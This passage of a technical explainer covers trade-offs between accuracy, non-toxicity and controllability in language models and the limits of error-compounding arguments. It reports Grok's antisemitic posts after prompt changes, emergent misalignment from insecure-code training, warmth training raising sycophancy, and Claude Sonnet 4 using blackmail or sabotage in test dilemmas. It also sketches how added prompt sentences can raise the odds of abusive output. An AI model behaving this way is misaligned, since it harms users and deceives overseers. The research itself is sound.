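If any refusal of a suspicious request earned a full point, training would not push the model toward the third answer. Multiplying the scores also prevents helpfulness from making up for abuse. The method still depends on the person or model that assigns the safety score. If that grader treats every mention of a minority as dangerous, the model will learn to avoid the subject.

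## When fixing one property changes another

A model that learns to avoid a subject insults fewer people, but it also follows fewer instructions. Although a single reply can meet one of the three requirements and fail the others, developers may be unable to change a model's performance on one without affecting another. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments, though one conflict follows from the definitions alone.

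### Control and fixed standards

A model that is fully controllable over a range of outputs that includes lies and insults will produce them when given the right input. A developer can prevent this only by making those outputs impossible to produce, which reduces someone's control over the model.

Who loses control depends on who sets the rule. If a bank forbids its assistant to insult anyone, customers lose some control but the bank doesn't, because it could lift the rule. If the model's developer builds the rule in, the bank loses control too. The bank would hardly mind, but a game studio that needs a villain who insults people would. LeCun doesn't specify whose control he means when he predicts systems that are factual, non-toxic and controllable.

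Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, shows what can happen when instructions outweigh a standard of decency. On 8 July 2025 it posted that people with surnames like "Steinberg" kept turning up in "anti-white" activism, named Adolf Hitler as the best person to deal with this, and called itself "MechaHitler" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

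xAI's explanation appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). An update the night before had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. The company tested the instructions to find the harmful ones, and blamed three lines. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engaging replies above its core values and repeat hate speech already present in a thread.

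So Grok was largely following its instructions. Matching a post's tone is harmless when replying to a holiday photo but not in a thread full of hatred. A bank that tells its assistant to match the customer's tone might not notice a problem until an abusive customer writes in. Musk attributed the problem to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts", which amounts to saying that users had too much control.

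xAI's account may be incomplete. A few days earlier, the company had also told Grok, in its public system prompt, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Grok had learned partly from posts on X. The Decoder points out that xAI publishes its prompts but little about its training data or methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fault lay in the instructions.

Instructions can override factuality in the same way. In February 2025, users found instructions for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change, according to Czopek.

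### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Training on examples that contain no abuse can cause similar behavior. Betley and others discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational.

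In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result and looked for its cause. They also trained GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then asked 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on subtly wrong advice produced slightly more malicious, illegal or unethical answers than training on obviously wrong advice.

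To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations $h$ as a sum of a few directions out of a very large set:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k$$

Each direction $d_k$ is called a feature, $b$ is a constant, and $a_k$ measures how active that feature is in a given text. Most of the $a_k$ are zero. The researchers compared the average activity of 2.1 million features before and after the harmful training and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that affected misconduct most strongly.

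The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misconduct, and subtracting it from the damaged models suppressed that misconduct. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the kind of character who would give it, along with that character's other behavior. This would also explain why educational examples did no harm, since a teacher can show a class insecure code without meaning any harm.

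A later paper, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation with results from four other models with downloadable weights. Steering a single feature raised misconduct to as much as 62% in normal models, or brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

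Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while steering it with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase them. The model therefore represents these kinds of failure at least partly separately, even though training on one narrow fault can disturb several properties at once.

Developers are unlikely to train a model only on bad answers, but they may train it on a mix of good and bad ones. Misconduct appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active at only 5% wrong answers, before a problem showed up on any of the 44 questions. Developers who can read the activations could therefore use it as an early warning. Training on just 120 examples of secure code then reduced the misconduct rate to 0.1%, though on a wider set of tests some bad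 behavior remained above its original level.

### Warmth and accuracy

A more ordinary request is to make an assistant friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how this affects factual answers. They had the chatbot's replies in real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. The original and warm versions of each model then answered questions about medicine, trivia, common myths and conspiracy theories.

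The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by more when the user was sad or mistaken.

| What the user's message added to the question | Extra errors in the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
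| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The paper's summary speaks of increases of 10 to 30 points, which must describe the worse cases and not the average.

The training process itself probably did not cause the extra errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, the changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. The researchers had expected warmth to reduce accuracy because people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting each other, and models learn from what people write.

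Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports that such a prompt raised errors by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B when users stated false beliefs. A bank that adds "be warm and supportive" to its prompt should therefore test how the assistant answers an upset customer who wrongly believes that transfers are free.

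### Strict formats and reasoning

Instructions about form may also affect accuracy. Many products need answers in JSON so that other software can read them, and researchers have disputed since 2024 whether this makes models reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that forcing valid JSON hurt performance on reasoning tasks. But on one of them, joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before working anything out. On a medical diagnosis task, the same restriction helped Gemini 1.5 Flash, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

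Kurt wrote the rebuttal *Say What You Mean* for .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. The blog post *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* agrees with the rebuttal that poor prompts and unfair comparisons explained most of the results for one model, but concludes that strict formats can still hurt performance.

The disagreement is partly about whether the loss comes from requesting a format or from enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two separately for ten models, using questions from science, mathematics and logic and four formats. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the models. For Claude and Grok, the last column covers only JSON.

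| Model | Accuracy in free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

For models with downloadable weights, most of the loss came from asking for a format in the prompt. The three newer closed models lost nothing when the prompt only asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano did very badly when software enforced formats other than JSON, losing 59 points in mathematics with XML.

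*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the cause. In its tests on competition mathematics, mentioning the format in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and enforcing the format caused most of the loss. Both papers still recommend the remedy described earlier, reasoning in free text first and formatting the answer afterwards.

There is also a proof that enforcement can't hurt. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, consider a model that has finished reasoning and only has to write its answer. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ on the way to the correct answer $y^*$. Masking divides by this total at every step, so

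$$P_{\text{masked}}(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \;\ge\; P(y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer, that the prompt and the reasoning are the same in both cases, and that an answer in the wrong form counts as wrong.

The last assumption matters a great deal. In the earlier example of the insurer's assistant, suppose the correct answer is "Not covered". Without a mask, the model would write exactly those words 10% of the time. Half of the probability is on allowed tokens at each of the first two steps, so masking raises this to 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 40%. But the unmasked model gave the correct answer 55% of the time, counting full sentences that meant the same. The theorem applies to software that can read only the required form, but not to a person who would understand either wording.

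In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on joining last letters, a mask on the final answer raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for the larger Qwen3.5-9B. Each model's reasoning was the same with and without the mask, so these gains don't contradict the losses that occur when a model has to reason inside the format.

Small models need the most care. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that for models with fewer than three billion parameters, producing the format can be a large part of the task, and the result may be a correctly formatted wrong answer. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scored form and content separately and found that enforcing the format removed structural errors in five small models but left a gap in content accuracy. Checking only for valid JSON would miss that gap.

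### Fixes that leave the rest alone

Some training changes one property with little effect on others. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and their scores in general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that Llama-8b's general knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. Cold training changed the models' tone without consistently reducing their accuracy. Among the methods in earlier sections, TruthRL cut false answers without making Llama worse at school mathematics, and preference training against toxicity did not lower scores on a general knowledge test.

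Anthropic reported a broader success on 28 August 2026. The German magazine article *Alignment sofort automatisiert* ("alignment immediately automated") describes a system in which Claude searched the literature for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehavior, tested them and kept what worked. The models improved on the benchmark for each kind of misbehavior and lost no general ability. According to the article, these results don't show that the improvements would hold outside those tests.

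Tests of general ability are also a weak check for side effects. The warm models scored almost the same as before on standard tests, but their error rate on other questions rose by 7 points. A developer who had run only the standard tests would have missed this and reported that the fix had no side effects. Developers only have evidence that a property stayed the same if they measured it.

Still, the conflicts between formats and reasoning, and between warmth and accuracy, seem to depend on how developers train the models. Newer closed models follow a requested format without the losses in reasoning seen in smaller open ones. The warmth study doesn't show that a friendly model has to agree with false beliefs, and training on examples that correct people kindly might well reduce the problem. But no training can remove the conflict between full control and a fixed standard.

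### Whether good behavior carries over

Even a fix that leaves other properties unchanged may not generalize to new situations. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes used blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas where it acted as an agent. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three such tests.

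| Added training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in dilemmas like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last method used the least text and resembled the test least, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only advised them in a chat. It also did best on a broader, automated check for misconduct. The quality of the advice was crucial, as misconduct was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

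In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the test, which mostly improved its test score. The model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training.

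Anthropic obtained these results on its own models with its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of zero does not guarantee safety. They conclude that examples of good behavior alone are often not enough, and warn that even their better methods may work less well on more capable models, though they have seen no sign of this yet.

The effects of harmful training can spread much further than anyone intended, as they did with training on insecure code, while the effects of good training may not spread far enough. Nobody can yet reliably predict how far the effects will spread, so developers have to measure them.

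### What to measure again after a change

After any change, a builder should repeat the tests for all three requirements, including the ones the change wasn't meant to affect. The table shows what a bank might see after making its assistant's tone warmer. All the figures are invented.

| Measurement (invented figures) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that customers rate as friendly | 61% | 84% |
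| Wrong answers to 1,000 fee questions | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Wrong answers when the customer states a wrong fee | 5% | 14% |
| Replies that follow every instruction | 93% | 92% |
| Insults in 10,000 replies to angry customers | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 2% |
| Harmful requests answered | 1% | 1% |

The change would look like a success from the first row alone. The third row is the most worrying, and a test with only neutral questions would have missed it.

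Asking the same questions before and after the change makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 fee answers went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right. If the new tone made no difference, those 40 answers should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The row for insults is much less informative, because even if the true rate had tripled to three in 10,000, about a fifth of such tests would find one insult or none.

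Some measurements deserve extra attention after particular changes:

- After a change to the system prompt, test hostile and one-sided conversations, where an instruction about tone can do the most harm.
- After training on new examples, test for abuse and bad advice even if the examples contain neither.
- After adding a required format, compare the accuracy of the answers with and without it, as well as checking that the format is valid.
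- After training a model to abstain or to avoid toxic text, count the harmless requests it now refuses and the answers it no longer gives.

A first check needn't cost much. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness with software that runs on an ordinary laptop, and access to the models cost less than $2 in total. One of the four, Claude Haiku, also graded the answers, so the comparison between models may favor it. This matters less to a bank comparing two versions of its own assistant with the same grader. The bank would still need to add its own fee questions and instructions, which no general test includes.

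## Whether token-by-token writing rules out a guarantee

Repeating the tests after every change shows a developer how often a model fails, but not whether it could ever stop failing. LeCun's argument that it can't, at least in long answers, rests on a short formula. If every token has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

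With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, a 1,000-token answer (about 750 words) is correct 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer is correct 0.7% of the time.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't rule out a guarantee, because it puts no lower limit on $e$. An error rate of about two in a million tokens would make a 5,000-token answer correct 99% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of $s$ is

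$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 in a row without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693, and at 99.99%, about 6,900. The last improvement would hardly show up in a test of single steps, but it makes the model useful for tasks ten times as long.

LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent, that they are equally likely at every token, and that the model never corrects one. He acknowledged in his interview with Lex Fridman that independence is a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). Dropping it changes the result a good deal. Suppose the average is still one error per thousand tokens, but errors come in runs of ten. A 1,000-token answer then contains 0.1 runs on average, and about 90% of answers contain no errors.

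### When only some tokens matter

In "The fee for this transfer is €6", a model could write "the" instead of "this" without doing any harm, but it has to get the 6 right. Suppose that only 5% of tokens are decisive in this way. A 1,000-token answer then has 50 chances to fail instead of 1,000, and at the same error rate it is correct

$$0.999^{50} = 95\%$$

of the time.

This improvement depends on many of the errors falling on tokens that aren't decisive. If the error rate averages one in a thousand over all tokens, but every error falls on a decisive one, the decisive tokens have an error rate of 2%. The answer is then correct $0.98^{50}$, or 36%, of the time, which is about the figure LeCun started with.

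Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a reply to LeCun on this distinction. They give the $k$ decisive tokens one error rate and the remaining tokens a much lower one:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

The result then depends mainly on how fast $k$ grows with the length of the text. The table uses an error rate of one in a thousand for decisive tokens and zero for the rest.

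| Number of decisive tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0% |
| 5% of them | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 50 at first, growing with the square root of the length | 95% | 85% | 61% |
| 50 at first, growing with the logarithm of the length | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| Always 50 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Arbuzov and colleagues suspect that the true pattern is in one of the last three rows, but they haven't measured it, and they describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings. They cite evidence that about 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, but a fixed share like this still leads to exponential decay, as the second row shows.

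Which row applies probably depends on the task. A long essay may have only a few decisive tokens, but a list of 200 fees has at least 200, and doubling the list doubles that minimum.

### When the model can correct itself

In LeCun's formula, a single error makes the whole answer wrong. The writer Gwern objected to this in 2023, in a LessWrong discussion that Arbuzov and colleagues cite. A model that reasons in writing can make a wrong estimate, correct it, and end with the right answer, so the chance of a wrong answer can fall as the text gets longer.

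Sawtell-Rickson gave a small Llama 3 model the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook instead. In other attempts it continued as if the false statement were true, so the model can correct an error it has been given but doesn't do so reliably.

A simple model shows how much repair could help. At each token, a writer who is on track goes wrong with probability $e$, and one who has gone wrong returns with probability $r$. The chance of being on track after $n$ tokens is

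$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

If $r$ is zero, this is LeCun's formula. If $r$ is 2%, so that a mistake lasts 50 tokens on average, the chance settles at 95% no matter how long the text gets.

That assumes the writer can notice every kind of mistake. The last row of the table assumes that 5% of errors go unnoticed forever.

| Repair | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
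|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0% |
| Every error, at 2% per token | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The same, but 5% of errors go unnoticed | 91% | 75% | 0.8% |

The exponential decay returns, but at about a twentieth of the original rate. For long texts, a developer should therefore worry more about the rate of errors the model fails to detect than about its total error rate. For example, if a model has learned an outdated fee, reasoning for longer gives it no evidence that the fee is wrong.

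A model also has to correct a mistake before the mistake has consequences. It can correct a wrong fee in its reasoning before the customer sees the answer, but an agent that has sent money to the wrong account may not be able to get it back.

### A proof that still rules out repair

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a much more careful version of LeCun's argument. Majumdar measures the distance between the model's text and a reference answer, and calls the text acceptable while that distance stays within a tolerance. Suppose that at every step, as long as the text is still acceptable, the next token has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of ruining it. Then for a text of $L$ tokens

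$$P(\text{acceptable}) \;\le\; \gamma\, e^{-\varepsilon L}$$

where $\gamma$ is at most 1 and shrinks when early errors make later ones more likely. (The $e$ here is the mathematical constant, 2.718.) With $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 and $\gamma$ = 1, the limit for 1,000 tokens is again 37%. But the errors no longer have to be independent or equally likely, so two of the objections to LeCun's formula don't apply in the same way.

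The proof still assumes that adding more text never brings the output closer to the reference answer, so later tokens can't undo an error. Whether this holds depends on which parts of the text the distance covers. Suppose a model's draft reads, "The fee is €5. No, that was last year's fee. It is now €6." The assumption holds if the distance covers every sentence, because the false one still counts after the correction. But if the distance covers only the conclusion, the correction removes the error and the assumption fails. Customers who see only a reasoning model's final answer care about the conclusion, so the proof doesn't apply to their case.

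Majumdar also discusses a distance based on meaning, which counts an error only when the model can no longer get back to the right answer. This makes the assumption much more plausible, but $\varepsilon$ becomes the rate of errors beyond repair, which could be far lower than the rate of all errors. The proof also needs a minimum risk above zero at every token. If some tokens carry no risk, such as the second half of a long word, that minimum is zero and the exponential factor disappears. Adding up the risk token by token would avoid this, but the result would depend on the number of decisive tokens, as in the reply by Arbuzov and colleagues.

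Majumdar also proves that a verifier can slow the decline by finding and replacing faulty text during writing. This should work well for code, where a program can spot a missing bracket within a few lines. It works badly for poetry, because nobody can judge how a line fits the whole poem before the rest is written.

Majumdar also proves a limit that applies to every architecture, whether or not it writes token by token. The limit is set by how much the input reveals about the right output. Suppose a transfer costs €6 from half of a bank's accounts and €8 from the other half. If a customer doesn't mention which account they have, a system that must name a single fee can be right at most half the time. The bank can raise the limit by telling the assistant which account the customer has. But no extra information would settle a matter of taste, such as which of two slogans is better.

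### How errors build up in practice

Sinha and colleagues tested this on a deliberately simple task. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without written reasoning, was nearly always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors.

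Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, so the error rate wasn't constant. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with right or wrong ones. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 if all the earlier totals were right, but they did worse as the researchers inserted more wrong totals. A model that continues text in the most likely way seems to continue the pattern of its own mistakes. LeCun's formula includes neither this effect nor its opposite, repair.

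Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after right ones, perhaps because they didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting old turns from the prompt also helped models that didn't reason, while telling them to check their answers didn't fully fix the problem. An operator whose assistant gets worse during long conversations could therefore try giving it a short, verified summary instead of the full history.

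Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than most work.

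### Failure rates on real tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how well they do on longer and more varied tasks, mostly in software. It records how long each task takes a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon.

Ord (2025) noticed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's results roughly fit LeCun's formula, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. If a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long.

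People's results did not fit a constant failure rate. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed 0.4% of those that took 12 hours, but they actually completed more than 20%. (Ord prints 6.25% instead of 0.4%, but that is the figure for 6 hours.) People may have been better at recovering from mistakes, but a mix of stronger and weaker people would produce a similar curve.

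Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits METR's data with a Weibull curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

The failure rate falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

The curves give similar results near the 50% horizon but very different ones for work that must be reliable. For a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes, and a Weibull curve with $k$ = 0.6 gives about 30 seconds. METR uses a third curve, whose 99% horizon is about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord concludes that the data can't show which curve is right.

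Even the failure rate's apparent fall may occur when the rate is constant on every task, as Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose that a model fails 50% of the time in each hour of a hard task and 10% of the time in each hour of an easy one, and that half the tasks of every length are hard. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks, which implies a failure rate of 30% in the first hour. It completes 21.7% of eight-hour tasks and 19.5% of nine-hour ones, which implies a failure rate of only 10% in the ninth. The rate seems to fall because almost all the long tasks that the model completes are easy ones.

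Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate stays constant throughout each task, a model should succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task. In the newer of METR's two datasets, the leading models typically succeeded twice in a row on a task as often as they succeeded once on a task only about 1.4 times as long. This suggests that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, which is worse than LeCun's formula assumes. But it could also mean that long tasks are harder per minute. The result was also no longer clear when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents in business decisions, also reports a failure rate that rises as the work goes on.

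The failure rate has meanwhile fallen a great deal. METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours, about 15 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, this would mean a fifteenth as many failures per minute of work. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. LeCun's exponential may therefore have roughly the right shape, but with a value of $e$ that keeps falling as models improve.

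Builders have reason to be cautious about the horizon figures, though. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about an hour. The estimates for long tasks are also rough, because only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that no task is longer than 30 hours, and that other reasonable curves could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% or double their 80% horizons. Models released since then are probably even harder to measure with these tasks.

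### A million steps without an error

A system can also be far more reliable than the model inside it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Earlier reasoning models had usually failed beyond five or six disks.

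Their system, MAKER, calls a model separately for every move. Each call receives the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but none of the earlier history. The system asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it is $k$ votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability $p$, and all wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), the chance of getting all $s$ moves right is

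$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

The table shows the result for a model that gets 99.9% of moves right.

| Required lead in votes | Chance of a million correct moves |
|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | about 1 in $10^{456}$ |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Without voting, LeCun's formula applies, and success is as unlikely as he predicted. When each move required a lead of three votes, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, completed the puzzle without an error. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. A model that got one move in ten wrong would need a lead of only eight votes for a 95% chance of success.

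The calculation depends on errors being independent between votes, and some weren't. When the model wrote very long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would explain. MAKER therefore discards such answers instead of trying to correct them, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

This shows that token-by-token writing does not make failure on a long task inevitable, since the model wrote every one of its answers that way. But the researchers had supplied the strategy, and they acknowledge that ordinary software can solve the puzzle. Each move also had a single right answer, and the system could compare answers exactly. Few tasks divide into steps like these, and voting can't correct a factual mistake that the model makes every time. Voting is unnecessary where a program can recognize a right answer, as with machine-checked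 proofs.

### Proofs that no program is always right

Other researchers argue that falsehoods are inevitable because of the limits of computation. The best-known proof is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). Mohsin, Umer and colleagues give a short version in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). They number the models and all possible questions, then define a "truth" that contradicts model 1 on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on.

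| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1's answer | yes | no | yes |
| Model 2's answer | no | no | yes |
| Model 3's answer | yes | yes | yes |
| Invented truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. If the construction keeps returning to each model, every one of them is wrong infinitely often. (The formula that Mohsin and colleagues print for this reaches each model only once, but going through them in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on works.)

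The invented truth is the opposite of what the models answer and doesn't describe anything in the world. The proof therefore shows that no model can match every conceivable truth, not that a model must get a bank's fees wrong. A program can store any finite list of fees in a table. *Hallucination is Inevitable* lists as a limitation that it doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computing abilities.

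Mohsin and colleagues also use a real problem, predicting whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always answer this correctly. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, a programmer could add a table of the right answers for those, and the combination would always be right. That would contradict Turing's proof, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

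But this theorem requires the model to answer yes or no every time. A system could avoid ever stating a falsehood by running the program for an hour, reporting that it stops if it does, and otherwise saying "I don't know".

These proofs apply to any computer program, so they also cover other architectures, including the planning systems that LeCun proposes. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from them that models need outside help such as retrieval and human intervention. That may be good advice, but the proofs are a poor reason to favor retrieval, because a model combined with a fixed collection of documents is still a computer program.

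Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger version, in which every possible program is wrong on infinitely many questions when judged against the same invented truth. They also explain why this needn't matter. Suppose that half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three, and so on. Infinitely many questions have more than 30 words, but together they make up only about one in a billion of the questions people ask. A system that got only those questions wrong would fail on infinitely many questions, but people would almost never ask one of them.

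Their main theorem is that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily low, whatever the correct answers are. The proof uses a program that memorizes the answers in its training data and returns a blank for any other question. With enough training, the data includes nearly every question users are likely to ask.

The proof requires an impractically large amount of data, as Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge. There are more than $10^{28}$ strings of 20 letters and spaces, and covering questions of that length would take even more examples, all with correct answers. So the theorem doesn't offer a practical way to build a better model. But it does show that limits on computability don't cause today's models to hallucinate, and that developers should look for the cause in the data and the training. Kalai and colleagues' statistical bound is much more useful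 for estimating how often to expect errors on facts that are rare in the training text.

### Behavior that training makes rare but not impossible

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) considers people who want the model to misbehave. Within a simplified mathematical framework, it proves that if a model has any chance of showing some behavior, there are prompts that trigger it, and longer prompts can make it more likely. Training that makes misbehavior rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack.

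For example, suppose a model continues a text either as a polite writer or, with odds of one in a million, as an abusive one. An attacker adds sentences that the abusive writer is twice as likely as the polite one to write, so each sentence doubles the odds of abuse. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, and after 30 they are more than a thousand to one in favor of abuse.

In this example, a bank that limited customers to 10 sentences would keep the chance of abuse at about 0.1%. Real attackers may find sentences that raise that chance much faster, and the theorem doesn't show how hard the right prompt is to find. The theorem also covers only the model itself, so a filter on the output could still block the abuse, although an attacker would then look for abuse that the filter misses.

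Changing the order in which a system writes would not be enough to solve this problem. A system that composed a whole page at once would be just as vulnerable if abusive pages had some small probability and the prompt could raise it. The protection comes from giving abusive text a probability of exactly zero, which a token-by-token model limited to the bank's 50 approved replies already does.

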